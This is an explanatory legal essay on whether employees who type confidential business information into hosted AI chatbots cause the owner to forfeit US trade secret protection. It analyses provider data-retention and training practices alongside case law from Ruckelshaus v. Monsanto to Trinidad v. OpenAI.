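# Does sharing confidential data with hosted language models forfeit trade secret protection?

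## What a trade secret is and what happens to text typed into a hosted model

A trade secret is information that has commercial value because competitors do not have it, and that its owner takes reasonable care to keep from them. Recipes, source code, customer lists, pricing models and furnace settings can all qualify. Owners do not have to register a trade secret, and the protection has no fixed term. In a 2026 article on AI and trade secrets, the law firm Ropes & Gray gives the usual example of the Coca-Cola formula, which has stayed protected for far longer than any patent would have lasted. But an owner can easily lose the protection, even if nobody steals anything, by publishing the information, telling it to someone who is free to repeat it, or looking after it badly. Losing protection through the owner's own disclosure or lack of care is called forfeiture.

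A hosted model runs on servers controlled by its provider, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Microsoft, so whatever a user types or uploads leaves the user's control before the model answers. In *AI Everywhere, Secrets at Risk*, a guide for American companies, Vinti and Choy (2026) report that most organisations that use generative AI use it this way. They add that the danger of forfeiting trade secret protection "rarely looks like theft" and usually comes from routine work, such as an employee summarising a clinical protocol or debugging the company's code.

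### The legal definition

The two most important American texts are the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (DTSA) and the Uniform Trade Secrets Act (UTSA). The DTSA is the federal statute that lets owners sue over stolen or misused secrets, and it relies on the definition in the United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021). The UTSA is a model law from 1979, amended in 1985, on which most states base their own statutes. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, publishes it with the drafters' comments. The federal definition covers "all forms and types" of financial, business, scientific, technical, economic or engineering information, in any medium. The UTSA has a shorter list of examples, such as formulas, programs, methods and processes.

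Both texts then set nearly identical conditions. The information must have "independent economic value, actual or potential", because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. The owner must also have taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret or, in the UTSA's wording, made efforts "reasonable under the circumstances". The statutes put secrecy and value in a single clause, but it helps to treat them separately, as Ropes & Gray do for their clients, which gives three requirements: secrecy, value and reasonable protection. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, likewise treats actual secrecy as a separate requirement.

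Information is secret if it is not generally known to, or readily ascertainable by, people who could make money from it. In 2016 Congress amended the federal definition to replace "the public" with any other person who can obtain economic value from the information. Under the UTSA commentary, a method of casting metal is not a trade secret if foundries know it well, even if the general public has never heard of it. Secrecy does not have to be total, and the commentary's standard of "relative secrecy" allows controlled disclosure to employees and licensees. A furnace setting in one software company's log is still not generally known among people who run furnaces, so a single prompt is unlikely to defeat this requirement unless the text gets out.

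Value from secrecy is usually the easiest of the three requirements to show. The value can be potential or negative. The drafters include the results of long and expensive research proving that a process does not work, since a competitor would gain by not having to repeat it. Failed test runs, which an engineer might paste into a chatbot without thinking, can therefore be trade secrets too.

A prompt does the most damage to an owner's claim to have taken reasonable measures to protect a secret. Neither text lists the measures required, but the drafters mention telling employees that a trade secret exists, limiting access to people who need it, and controlling entry to the plant. They also note that courts do not demand extreme or unduly expensive precautions against industrial espionage. Jones Day's *Trade Secrets and Generative AI*, a 2023 law firm note, cites a Kansas case, *Fireworks Spectacular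 v. Premier Pyrotechnics* (2001), in which an owner let a customer see its secrets through a good-faith error, acted at once on discovering it, and still satisfied the requirement. But a prompt is a dated record of how the owner treated the information, and Ropes & Gray warn that submitting it may itself become evidence that the owner failed to maintain secrecy.

The owner has to prove that the information qualifies as a trade secret. Vinti and Choy cite a 2023 appeals court decision, *Synopsys v. Risk Based Security*, for the point that trade secrets carry no presumption of validity. Since no office certifies a secret in advance, a company might not discover that its chatbot use had forfeited protection until years later, when it sues a former employee or a rival and the defendant's lawyers ask to see the prompts.

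The owner of a valid trade secret has a claim only against someone who misappropriates it. A person misappropriates a secret by acquiring it while knowing, or having reason to know, that someone obtained it by improper means, which include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage and breach of a duty of secrecy. A person also misappropriates a secret by disclosing or using it without consent, if that person used improper means to get it, received it under a duty to keep it secret or limit its use, or knew or should have known that it came through someone who had used improper means or owed such a duty. The definition also covers some secrets learned by accident or mistake, though the UTSA's drafters exclude mistakes that amount to a lack of reasonable care by the owner. Reverse engineering and independent discovery are lawful.

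A provider does not use improper means when it receives text that a user willingly submits. Its liability for any later use would depend mainly on whether it owed a duty of confidentiality, which is an obligation, created by a contract or the circumstances, not to disclose the information or use it for other purposes. Such a duty makes the disclosure a controlled one and gives the owner someone to sue if the provider breaches it. Without the duty, the owner may have neither protection.

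### The path of a prompt

Suppose an engineer at a company that coats turbine parts copies a page of process settings (temperatures, hold times, gas flows) into a chat window and asks for a shorter cycle. Transmission and processing are much the same for every account, but what happens to the page from logging onward depends mostly on which account the engineer used. Free and individual paid accounts fall under the provider's consumer terms, while company accounts and access through a programming interface (API) fall under business terms. OpenAI tells users that their plan, account type and workspace settings determine which data controls they have.

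**Transmission.** The text travels to the provider's servers, and other companies may handle it along the way. OpenAI's developer documentation says, for instance, that the company uses a Cloudflare service so that requests to its US and European addresses are decrypted inside the chosen region. If the model calls an outside tool, the tool operator's own retention policy covers whatever the model sends. Microsoft, which sells access to models from OpenAI and others through its Azure cloud, offers a "Global" option that may process text in any region where the model runs, although stored data stays in the region the customer picked.

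**Processing.** The model computes a reply from the text, while filters check both the prompt and the reply for harmful content. To avoid repeating work, the provider may cache the intermediate numbers the model computed from the prompt. OpenAI may store these numbers, encrypted, for up to 24 hours on the machine that computed them.

Providers usually keep copies of prompts and replies after the model has answered. Consumer accounts save chats to the user's history, which Google keeps for 18 months by default, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. On OpenAI's API, the logs that the company uses to detect abuse may hold prompts and replies for up to 30 days by default. Some API features store more. For example, a file uploaded for reuse stays until the customer deletes it or it reaches an expiry date the customer has set. OpenAI can approve business customers for zero data retention,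 under which it does not store prompts and outputs after answering, apart from stated exceptions.

**Automated abuse checks.** Software checks for misuse on business accounts as well as consumer ones. Microsoft says its algorithms search for suspicious content or behaviour, and when they find some, the system may select a sample of the customer's prompts for review. AI models review the sample by default, with people added where necessary. A legitimate company's recipe for a toxic chemical intermediate could be flagged, while settings for coating turbine parts probably would not be.

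**Human review.** Business and consumer accounts differ in when staff can read prompts. On Microsoft's business service, authorised employees can open prompts only after the monitoring system has flagged them or when they belong to a potentially abusive pattern. Google's consumer reviewers, some of whom work for outside contractors, also read a subset of chats to judge and improve the answers, and Google asks users not to enter confidential information that they would not want a reviewer to see. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to contractors. This helps with privacy but does little to protect a trade secret, because the furnace settings are just as useful to a competitor without the engineer's name on them.

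*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) analysed 28 documents from six American developers, mostly as they stood in May 2025. It concluded that all six appear to train on consumer chats by default but typically exclude enterprise customers' data. The evidence for Amazon is weaker because it comes from a notice in the chat interface, as Amazon's written policies did not address the matter. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, the company may train on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out, and does not train on business or API content unless the organisation opts in.

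Sending feedback can let a provider use text that it otherwise would not. If a Gemini user has turned off activity saving but sends feedback on an answer, the feedback includes up to 24 hours of chats, which Google may review and use to improve its products. For OpenAI's API customers, one way to opt in to data sharing is to give feedback in the company's testing tool.

When a consumer deletes a conversation, Anthropic removes it from the visible history immediately and from its storage within 30 days, according to the company's *How long do you store my data?*. But Anthropic may keep flagged content for up to two years, and chats that the user has allowed it to train on for up to five years in de-identified form. If people have reviewed a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, even if the user deletes it. Anthropic states that it will not use a deleted chat to train future models,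 but that the chat remains in models already trained and in training runs under way.

### Why answering a prompt differs from training on it

Early legal commentary tended to blur this distinction. Jones Day wrote in 2023 that generative AI applications "capture and store their inputs to train their models". This is true of some accounts but not others, and it conflates storing inputs with training on them.

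A language model consists largely of numbers called weights, which are set during training. Ordinarily, the model uses these weights to answer a question without changing them. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) distinguishes between putting a fact in the prompt and training the model on it. If the fact is in the prompt, the model uses its original weights to process the fact and the question together. If the developer trains the model on the fact instead, the weights change, and the model is then given only the question. Anything it has retained of the fact must therefore be in the new weights.

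If the engineer's page appears only in the engineer's prompt, it doesn't affect the model's reply to a competitor who asks about coating cycles, because the competitor's prompt doesn't contain it. If the provider then trains a new model on the page, everyone who uses that model is using weights that the page influenced. Whether anyone could extract the settings depends on memorisation, which means storing particular training text in a form the model can reproduce. A later section examines memorisation.

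David C and Paul J, technical directors at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explained in *ChatGPT and large language models* (March 2023) that a query does not automatically enter the model for others to find, but that the provider can see and store it and will "almost certainly" use it for development at some point. Their first point still mostly holds. In *Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey of how models learn after deployment, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write that computation spent on a single query "usually leaves the system unchanged". They describe two exceptions: test-time training, which updates some of the model's parameters while it is in use, and external memory, which saves information outside the weights for later sessions to retrieve. Microsoft rules out test-time training for its business service, where it calls the models "stateless". Memory is already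 common in consumer products, and King and colleagues found that four of the six developers offered personalisation that carries over between chats. Because this memory is meant to tailor answers to the user who supplied the details, its main effect is to keep a secret on the provider's servers for longer rather than to reveal it to other people.

### The argument for forfeiture

Put the definition next to the path of the prompt and a simple argument appears that the engineer has just forfeited the company's secret. It has four premises:

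1. Telling a secret to someone with no duty of confidentiality ends its protection.
2. Typing the secret into a hosted model tells it to another party.
3. The provider owes no duty of confidentiality.
4. The disclosure was the owner's own act.

The US Supreme Court stated the opening premise in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). The other premises are more open to dispute. An owner might reply that a hosted model is a tool, so typing into it discloses nothing to anyone, or might produce a contract in which the provider promises confidentiality. Whether the owner has such a contract depends on the account, so the argument for forfeiture is stronger for some accounts than for others. It looks strongest when an engineer has used a consumer account with training switched on, because the provider reserves the right to read the text and train on it. Ropes & Gray read the early American decisions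 as favouring forfeiture for public tools, but say the result depends heavily on the platform's terms, technical configuration and confidentiality controls.

The company might also argue that the engineer had no permission to disclose the settings. Under both statutes, disclosing a secret without the owner's consent and in breach of a duty is misappropriation, which would make the company the victim. But if the settings then become generally known in the industry, the secret is lost whoever was at fault, and the company is left with a claim against the person responsible.

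An owner can lose trade secret protection even if nothing leaks, because taking reasonable measures to keep information secret is part of the definition of a trade secret. If the company never told its staff that the settings were secret, had no rule about AI services and let anyone open the file, a court could find that there was no trade secret, even if the provider deleted the page unread and never trained on it. Carelessness can also occur without an outside provider. Vinti and Choy give the example of an AI tool that an organisation has set up to save its outputs, including secrets, in shared areas of the organisation's own systems, where employees with no need to know can open them.

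## When telling another party ends secrecy

The argument for forfeiture starts from the premise that telling a secret to someone with no duty of confidentiality ends its protection. The case usually cited for this is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), a U.S. Supreme Court decision about pesticides. A federal court has since applied one sentence of that opinion to ChatGPT, in *Trinidad v. OpenAI*.

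### What the Supreme Court decided in Monsanto

A company that wants to sell a pesticide in the United States has to submit test data and register the product with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which has handled registration since 1970. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million producing such data and guarded it closely because competitors could have used it. But Congress had allowed the EPA to consult one company's data when judging a later applicant's product, and to release health and safety data to the public. Monsanto sued, arguing that this took its property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids.

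The Court therefore had to decide whether a trade secret is property. It held that the Fifth Amendment protects a trade secret if state law (here, Missouri's) treats it as property. While explaining how far the property right extends, the Court wrote that an owner loses it by telling the secret to people with "no obligation to protect the confidentiality of the information", or by otherwise making it public. It cited a Missouri decision and a trade secrets treatise.

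This sentence didn't decide the case. The two sides had already agreed that much of the data contained or related to trade secrets, and the Court went on to ask whether the government had taken them. The sentence also says the right ends only if the recipient has no obligation of confidentiality, and it doesn't require that obligation to be in writing. Without this condition, a company would lose its secrets by telling its own staff.

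The outcome depended heavily on what the government had promised when Monsanto submitted each batch of data. Before October 1972, the pesticide statute did not specify what officials could do with safety data. A separate criminal statute punished federal employees who leaked trade secrets, but the Court did not regard that as a guarantee of confidentiality. Without an express promise, Monsanto could not reasonably expect the EPA to keep the data confidential.

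Between October 1972 and September 1978, companies could mark their data as trade secrets. If the EPA agreed with the label, it could not publish the data or use it for other applicants. The Court called this an explicit guarantee and held that breaking it could be a taking. Congress then changed the law to give companies ten years of exclusive use for data on new active ingredients, but also to let the EPA publish much of the health and safety data at any time. Monsanto knew this and kept submitting data in exchange for the right to sell pesticides, so it could not claim a taking when the EPA did what the statute allowed.

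These results are hard to apply directly to chatbots because the Court was asking whether the government might owe Monsanto money, not whether its information was still a trade secret. But a company that pastes text into a hosted model could be in any of the same positions as Monsanto. The provider may have promised nothing, promised confidentiality, or announced in advance that it will use the text. Under the Court's reasoning, a company has little basis for expecting confidentiality unless the provider promised it.

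### Sharing a secret without losing it

Businesses often have to share secrets to make money from them, and the law has long let them do so without losing protection. Under the Restatement of Torts (1939), an influential summary of the common law by the American Law Institute, an owner may tell employees who use the information and others "pledged to secrecy". The UTSA's official comment also allows such sharing, because it describes the requirement as relative secrecy.

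Courts have also accepted imperfect security around a secret. In *K-2 Ski Company v. Head Ski Co* (1974), a ski manufacturer gave occasional tours of its plant but did not let competitors' staff see how it made the skis. Security was not tight, but the trial court found that visitors could not have discovered the process and that it remained secret. The appeals court found no clear error.

The ski company's visitors learned nothing useful, but in the Fifth Circuit's *Metallurgical Industries v. Fourtek Inc* (1986) the company had actually disclosed its secret, which makes the case more helpful to a careless owner. Metallurgical recovered tungsten carbide, a very hard material used in drills and cutting tools, from scrap. It bought a furnace from Therm-O-Vac, found that it worked badly, and modified it with smaller crucibles, chill plates, new heating elements and a filter for the pumps. It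 hid its furnaces from public view and required everyone authorised to see them to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA).

But when Metallurgical wanted a second furnace in 1978, it gave everything it had learned to another manufacturer, Consarc, and apparently let Consarc's employees watch the first furnace run. Consarc never built the second one. In 1980 Metallurgical also disclosed information to a European licensee that paid it royalties. Meanwhile Irvin Bielefeldt, who had represented Therm-O-Vac in the original deal, helped found a new company, Fourtek, which sold a furnace with the same modifications to Smith International. When Metallurgical sued, Smith argued that there was no longer a secret because Metallurgical had already told two other companies.

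The Fifth Circuit rejected the argument that Metallurgical's disclosures had ended secrecy. It treated them as limited because Metallurgical had told only two businesses, in deals from which it expected to profit. Metallurgical had not shown that either business owed it a duty of confidentiality. The court said that evidence of such a duty would have strengthened its case, but that confidentiality "is not a requisite; it is only a factor to consider".

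Read literally, this contradicts the Supreme Court's statement that telling even one person who has no duty of confidentiality ends protection. There are good reasons not to rely on it too heavily. The Fifth Circuit was applying Texas common law, under which judges weighed many factors and required only secrecy, whereas the DTSA and the UTSA make reasonable measures part of the definition. The trial judge had also ended the case before it reached the jury, so the appeals court had to read the evidence in Metallurgical's favour. It ordered a new trial against Bielefeldt and did not find that the secret existed. Still, the rule on limited disclosure has lasted. The North Carolina Business Court quoted it in 2022, according to Syfert's *Metallurgical Industries Inc. v. Fourtek, Inc*, a page that tracks citations of the case.

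The turbine-coating company from the previous section could try the same defence. Its engineer told only one business, made no public announcement, and was trying to save the company money. The defence is weaker here because Metallurgical chose Consarc as a possible supplier and had an obvious reason to give it the details, whereas an AI provider takes text from anyone who opens an account, on terms the provider wrote.

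### When the recipient has no duty, or the duty runs out

More recent federal decisions have been stricter than the Fifth Circuit's. The Second Circuit's *Turret Labs v. CargoSprint* (2022) concerned Dock EnRoll, a program for scheduling air cargo shipments and paying the fees. Turret Labs licensed it to Lufthansa's American cargo business, which decided who could log in. Turret Labs alleged that CargoSprint posed as a freight forwarder to get access, then reverse engineered the program and built a copy.

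The Second Circuit upheld the dismissal of the trade secret claims because Turret Labs had not alleged that Lufthansa or any other user had to keep the information confidential. Turret Labs pointed to its servers in monitored cages and its password-controlled access. The judges called the secured servers "largely irrelevant", since Lufthansa could give someone a login, and that person could view the program's functions and replicate them.

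The ruling is a summary order, which does not bind later courts, and it was based on what Turret Labs had left out of its complaint. An important difference from a chatbot user's case is that the claimed secret consisted mostly of functions that everyone who used the program could see, whereas other customers cannot see the furnace settings in one customer's chat. But Lufthansa's position resembles an AI provider's, because it had access with the owner's permission and nobody had alleged that it owed a duty of confidentiality. An AI provider's encryption and guarded data centres may keep out intruders, but they do not stop the provider from using a secret that it is free to use.

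The Second Circuit found support in other appeals courts. In Farmers Edge v. Farmobile (2020), the Eighth Circuit ruled against a company that had shared information with a third party not obliged to keep it confidential. The company also lacked other policies for safeguarding its secrets. In InteliClear v. ETC Global Holdings (2020), the Ninth Circuit found reasonable measures where a software company had encrypted its source code and made licensees agree to confidentiality. These decisions make the premise a sound working rule, though *Fourtek* leaves room for exceptions. A company that has told its secret to an AI provider would be unwise to rely on those exceptions if it could instead show that the provider owed it a duty of confidentiality.

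A duty of confidentiality can also expire. In the Ninth Circuit's *BladeRoom Group Ltd. v. Emerson Electric Co.* (2021), BladeRoom and Emerson, both builders of modular data centres, had signed an NDA in August 2011 while discussing whether Emerson would buy BladeRoom. The sale fell through. Emerson later won a contract to build a data centre for Facebook, and BladeRoom sued, saying that the design copied its technology. A jury awarded BladeRoom $30 million, and the judge added $30 million in punitive damages.

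The appeal concerned a clause that said the parties' obligations would continue after negotiations ended, "provided that this agreement shall terminate" two years from its date. The trial judge thought it absurd that an agreement meant to protect information would release it after two years, and stopped Emerson from arguing that it did. The Ninth Circuit, applying English contract law as the parties had agreed, read the words literally and held that the duty of confidentiality had ended in August 2013. Emerson had pitched its design before that date and signed the building contract after it, and the jury had not said when the misuse occurred. The court therefore threw out the verdict and ordered a new trial.

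The court quoted the formula from *Monsanto*, as repeated in a California case, and treated the end of the written duty as possibly decisive for both the trade secret claim and the contract claim. It did not rule that BladeRoom's secrets had lost protection.

Courts disagree about how an expired NDA affects trade secret protection. The law firm Holland & Knight (2018) contrasts two approaches. In Marketel v. Priceline (2002), the Federal Circuit reasoned that the NDA had replaced any implied duty of confidentiality, so no duty remained once it expired. Two federal courts in California, one of them hearing an earlier stage of the BladeRoom litigation, treated expiry as only one fact for the jury to consider in deciding whether the owner had protected its secrets. *Trade Secrets 2026* (Gershenson and Pope, 2026) describes another claim that failed because the agreement no longer limited the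 defendant's use of the information. The confidentiality clause in an AI service's contract is therefore worth checking for an end date, since a secret such as a furnace setting may stay valuable for decades, long after the company has switched providers.

### Duties that nobody signed

A recipient can owe confidentiality without having signed anything. In *Fourtek*, Metallurgical's president testified that he told Bielefeldt he expected confidentiality. The Fifth Circuit acknowledged that the references to confidentiality were few, but thought them enough for a reasonable jury to find a confidential relationship. It added that misappropriation is a wrong even without a contract, so Metallurgical could have sued if the parties had never signed a purchase agreement.

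Business custom can also preserve secrecy. Faegre Drinker's *Federal Court Addresses Trade-Secret Protection When Startups Pitch to Venture Capital Investors* (2026) reports on Neuron Space v. Blue Cubed, a case in the Northern District of California. Neuron, a satellite communications company, had shown investors and potential partners photographs of how it arranged its components. It had no NDAs with them but had labelled the slides "Confidential & Proprietary". Neuron's expert testified that investors would damage their own credibility by passing such slides around, while the other side's expert testified that investors generally do not treat pitches as confidential. The judge held that "implicit business expectations" could be enough, and left the disagreement for trial.

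In both cases the owner had communicated that the information was confidential, and the recipient, a person or firm, could have refused it on those terms. A chatbot user can type "confidential" at the top of a prompt, but the provider does not seem to agree to anything by letting its software answer. Usually the user has already accepted the provider's standard terms, which set out what the provider may do with the text.

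Those terms can defeat an implied duty. A court that follows *Marketel* may hold that the written agreement governs confidentiality and excludes any unwritten duty. Even without that rule, a user can hardly claim a shared understanding that the provider would use the text only to answer the prompt if the terms also allow training on it. Monsanto was in a similar position after 1978, when it submitted data knowing how the EPA could use it. Google's warning to consumer users about entering confidential information further weakens any claim of mutual understanding.

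The question is harder when the terms don't mention confidentiality. Written Description's *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* (2025), a post on an intellectual property blog, notes that ChatGPT's ordinary terms do not promise users confidentiality, while OpenAI's enterprise terms contain mutual confidentiality protections. The post concludes that an ordinary user would find it very hard to sue OpenAI for taking a secret. That seems right, although omitting a promise of confidentiality is not quite the same as refusing to keep information confidential. If a user had opted out of training and the terms did not otherwise address use, the user's lawyer could at least argue, as Neuron did, that people in the industry expect such text to stay private. The enterprise terms would count against that argument, because they suggest that OpenAI promises confidentiality expressly when it intends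 to provide it.

### Is a chatbot like a public posting?

Some lawyers compare pasting a secret into a chatbot to publishing it. IPWatchdog's 2026 article *Navigating Recent Developments in Generative AI and Trade Secret Protection* concludes that sharing confidential information with a public AI platform without proper safeguards is "legally equivalent to disclosing it to the world". The comparison can be tested against cases from the 1990s, when courts first had to decide whether secrets posted on the internet were still protected.

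Two of these involved the Religious Technology Center, a Scientology organisation that claimed trade secrets in the church's advanced course materials. In *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom On-Line Com* (1995), in the Northern District of California, a former member named Dennis Erlich had posted some of these materials to an internet discussion group. The church had protected them with safes, alarms, electronic sensors and confidentiality agreements, which the judge found more than adequate. But Erlich said that other people had anonymously posted much of the material before he did. The judge reasoned that over 25 million people could have read those postings, and that anyone hoping to compete with the church would probably look there. The judge therefore concluded that the posted works had become generally known to potential competitors, even though the original posters had probably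 obtained them improperly.

The judge was troubled that an anonymous internet user could destroy a valuable secret and leave its owner with nobody to sue. Two months later, the Eastern District of Virginia reached the same result in *Religious Technology Center v. Lerma* (1995), a dispute with The Washington Post over similar documents that had been online for more than ten days. The court held that a secret on the internet is "effectively part of the public domain, impossible to retrieve".

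Posting a trade secret does not always end its secrecy. Sprankling, in *Trade Secrets in the Artificial Intelligence Era*, cites DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner, in which a California appeals court said that a secret could survive a posting so obscure or brief that the people who could profit from the secret never learned it.

A prompt is even less public than an obscure posting, because competitors cannot read it. In the *Netcom* dispute, according to the later ruling reproduced by Digital Law Online, Erlich's messages passed automatically through a local bulletin board to Netcom's servers, where they stayed for eleven days and could be downloaded by customers and other networks. The church lost its secrets because of that public access. An AI provider also copies and stores the user's text, often for longer, but it does not offer one customer's prompts to the others for download.

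The church's dispute over some of its course materials in a California court file, which any member of the public could ask to see, is an even closer comparison. The Northern District of California refused to assume that the materials had become generally known just because the file had been open for a time. The Eastern District of Virginia was stricter, noting that the file had been open for 28 months and that the Post had got a copy simply by asking the clerk. Church members had been checking out the file and holding it all day to stop others from reading it, but this did not persuade the judge that the materials were still secret. A provider's logs are much less accessible than that file. If a competitor cannot get a confidential page by asking for it, the claim that the page is generally known has to rest on an actual leak or on the possibility of extracting the page from a model trained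 on it.

IPWatchdog's statement has some support in *Monsanto*, where the Supreme Court said that telling someone with no obligation to keep the secret has the same consequence as telling the public. But the two kinds of disclosure can lead to different results. Publication destroys the secrecy itself, so the owner's precautions no longer matter, as happened in the church's case. Telling one company that has no obligation of secrecy mainly raises doubt about whether the owner took reasonable measures, and a court can weigh that disclosure against the owner's other precautions and their cost, as courts did in cases such as *Rockwell v. DEV*.

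Suppose the engineer pastes the turbine-coating settings into a consumer chatbot, and a month later a rival bribes a technician for them. If the engineer had instead posted the settings on a public forum, the rival could have read them there lawfully, and a lawsuit would protect very little. If the only outside copy is on the provider's servers, the rival probably had no easy lawful way to get them. A substantial element of secrecy would then remain under the Restatement's old test, which asked whether others would have difficulty getting the information without improper means. A court that applied the Supreme Court's sentence strictly would still rule for the rival, with no clear benefit to the public. A court could avoid this result by following *Fourtek*, at least where the owner was otherwise careful.

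### Cloud storage and email

Companies stored secrets on other companies' computers long before chatbots existed. An engineer who saves the coating settings to a cloud drive, or emails them to a colleague, also leaves a copy with an outside provider. If that alone counted as telling someone with no obligation to keep the secret, many companies would already have forfeited theirs. None of the decisions above holds that it does. In *Turret Labs*, the problem was that Lufthansa was free to share access, and the location of the servers made no difference.

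The comparison with cloud storage and email is probably the best argument against treating every prompt as a disclosure. Storage and email providers return or deliver the contents unchanged and have no need to use them for anything else. An AI provider has to process the contents to write an answer, but that alone does not make it any freer to use them. The comparison becomes much weaker if the provider also reserves the right to train on the text or have reviewers read it, as providers often do with consumer accounts. A storage company that claimed similar rights over its customers' files would raise the same problem.

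An email also has a recipient other than the email service. If the engineer emails the settings to a supplier who has not agreed to keep them confidential, the engineer's company has told the supplier, and the case looks like *Farmers Edge*. Nobody would normally say that the company had told the email service too. A message to a chatbot has no separate recipient, so either the provider is the recipient or the engineer has used software and told nobody.

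## Trinidad v. OpenAI, the first ruling on the question

On January 5, 2026, Judge Jon Tigar of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed a ChatGPT user's trade secret claim against OpenAI, largely because she had developed the alleged secrets in ChatGPT. IPWatchdog calls this the first decision to directly address sharing a secret with a generative AI platform, and several law firms now cite it in warnings to clients. But the *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* devotes less than two pages to its trade secret reasoning, and the plaintiff's case was unusually weak.

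### The plaintiff and her secrets

Rebecca Trinidad sued OpenAI in July 2025 without a lawyer. She said she had devised "proprietary methodologies for cultivating emergent identity and sovereign agency" in AI systems while doing research on OpenAI's platforms. They included the Tzimtzum Framework, the Triune Architecture, a design for getting several AI agents to work together, and a modular companion device called the Soul Shard. She had filed provisional patent applications for much of this work two days before suing.

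Trinidad alleged that OpenAI and its partners had taken her ideas and sold them as their own. She claimed that she had induced ChatGPT to develop memory that lasted across conversations, and that the ChatGPT Agent and the "Study Together" feature came from her frameworks. She said other companies had helped OpenAI break up the Soul Shard and sell it as a portable device, a plush toy mount and a desktop bot. She also alleged that days after she sent OpenAI a "Notice of Ownership", the company disabled the persona she had cultivated on her consumer account, and then sold the same functions to enterprise clients.

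OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case before anyone had gathered evidence. At that stage, a federal court assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they amount to a plausible claim. So OpenAI never had to show what it had done with Trinidad's chats, and the judge made no findings about whether any employee had read them or any model had been trained on them. Judges read complaints from people without lawyers generously, but they cannot supply a required element that the plaintiff left out.

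### Why the judge found no trade secret

A DTSA plaintiff must prove that she had a trade secret, that the defendant misappropriated it, and that this caused or threatened damage. Judge Tigar stopped at the first requirement. He noted that Trinidad identified her secrets only as "protocols and frameworks" and had not alleged any reasonable measures to keep them secret.

The judge next considered how Trinidad had developed the frameworks. She admitted using ChatGPT, and he accepted OpenAI's argument that this "would have required her to voluntarily share the information" with the company. He then directly applied the sentence in *Monsanto* about telling a secret to people with no obligation to protect it. Because Trinidad had done that, he concluded, her property right was extinguished.

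This reasoning contains all four premises of the argument for forfeiture, but Trinidad contested hardly any of them. She did not argue that ChatGPT was a tool and that typing material into it disclosed nothing to anyone. She had typed the material herself, so the judge did not have to decide whether an employee had acted without permission.

The judge also did not discuss whether OpenAI owed Trinidad a duty of confidentiality, although the sentence from *Monsanto* applies only if the recipient has none. Ropes & Gray's *Is Your Secret Safe with AI?* (2026) describes the ruling as one about a consumer service whose terms imposed no such duty. That is a reasonable guess at what the judge assumed, but he did not examine the terms to confirm it. The assumption mattered little here, because a plaintiff must show that her secret exists and Trinidad had not alleged any duty. A company whose contract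 with OpenAI contains a confidentiality clause could argue that *Monsanto* does not apply.

Judge Tigar dismissed the case with prejudice, so Trinidad cannot file the same claims again. Courts normally let a plaintiff rewrite a defective complaint unless no additional facts could save it. He refused because her claims rested on the "highly improbable notion" that she had greatly improved ChatGPT by using it, and that OpenAI had monitored her and commercialised the results. Courts had also repeatedly dismissed as frivolous her similar lawsuits against other AI companies, including one against Anthropic in August 2025. The dismissal with prejudice is therefore weak evidence of how a court would treat a user with a believable story. A company that had left its precautions out of a first complaint would probably get a chance to add them.

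### Ownership and consent

Trinidad first replied that OpenAI's terms made her the owner of ChatGPT's output. The judge answered that the information also had to be secret, and that Trinidad had disclosed her ideas to OpenAI whether or not she still owned them. This part of the ruling is hard to fault. An author owns a published novel, but its plot is not a trade secret. Similarly, a clause giving users ownership of their outputs does not settle who may read them.

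Her second reply was that her consent should not count because the terms were a coercive "contract of adhesion", a standard contract that the weaker party must take or leave. She also argued that they were unconscionable, or too unfair to enforce. Judge Tigar did not decide whether the terms were unconscionable. He said the question under the DTSA was whether she had taken reasonable measures, and that she had consented to disclosure by accepting the terms. He therefore could not find a trade secret "whether or not Trinidad's consent is enforceable as a contractual matter".

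There is a good argument for separating the two questions. Secrecy depends partly on what the owner did, and the recipient still has the information after a court strikes down the contract. Even if the court had thrown out every clause that favoured OpenAI, Trinidad would still have typed her frameworks into the company's service without any promise from it to keep them secret.

But the judge's wording is too broad if it means that accepting any provider's terms is consent to disclosure. A person who accepts the terms but never types anything has disclosed nothing. And if the terms require the provider to keep prompts confidential, accepting them is one way an owner can protect a secret. The judge's conclusion makes sense only if the terms leave the provider free to use or repeat the text, and he didn't examine whether OpenAI's terms did.

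The validity of consent can also matter more than he allowed. Suppose a provider tells customers that it deletes every prompt immediately, then secretly keeps the prompts and sells the useful ones. The customers consented to share their prompts, but the provider got their secrets by misrepresentation, which is an improper means. It would be strange to hold that the customers forfeited their rights by believing the provider. Trinidad, by contrast, objected to a take-it-or-leave-it contract for a service she could have declined to use.

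As the *Marketel* decision showed, a written agreement can displace an implied duty of confidentiality. If a court struck down the written terms, a user could also argue that an implied duty applied instead. She would still need some evidence that the provider understood the material to be confidential. Trinidad sent her notice of ownership after she had done the work, which would probably have been too late.

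### How much depends on Trinidad's own case

Trinidad alleged no precautions at all. A company with ordinary security could have alleged some, and courts often accept modest ones at the pleading stage. Greenberg Traurig's *Trade Secrets Year in Review 2025* describes a Fourth Circuit ruling that a software owner had alleged enough by stating that its employees had to sign confidentiality agreements, although the defendants objected that such agreements were insufficient on their own. *Startup's Accent Translation Trade Secrets Suit Can Proceed* (Weld, 2025) reports that a federal judge in California let an AI startup pursue its claim that another company had stolen its accent translation technology. The defendant argued that the startup did too little to protect its secrets, but the judge did not consider that a reason to dismiss the case so early. Neither ruling was about text typed into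 a chatbot, so they don't answer the point from *Monsanto*, but they do suggest that the turbine-coating company, with its NDAs and restricted files, could avoid the first of Trinidad's problems.

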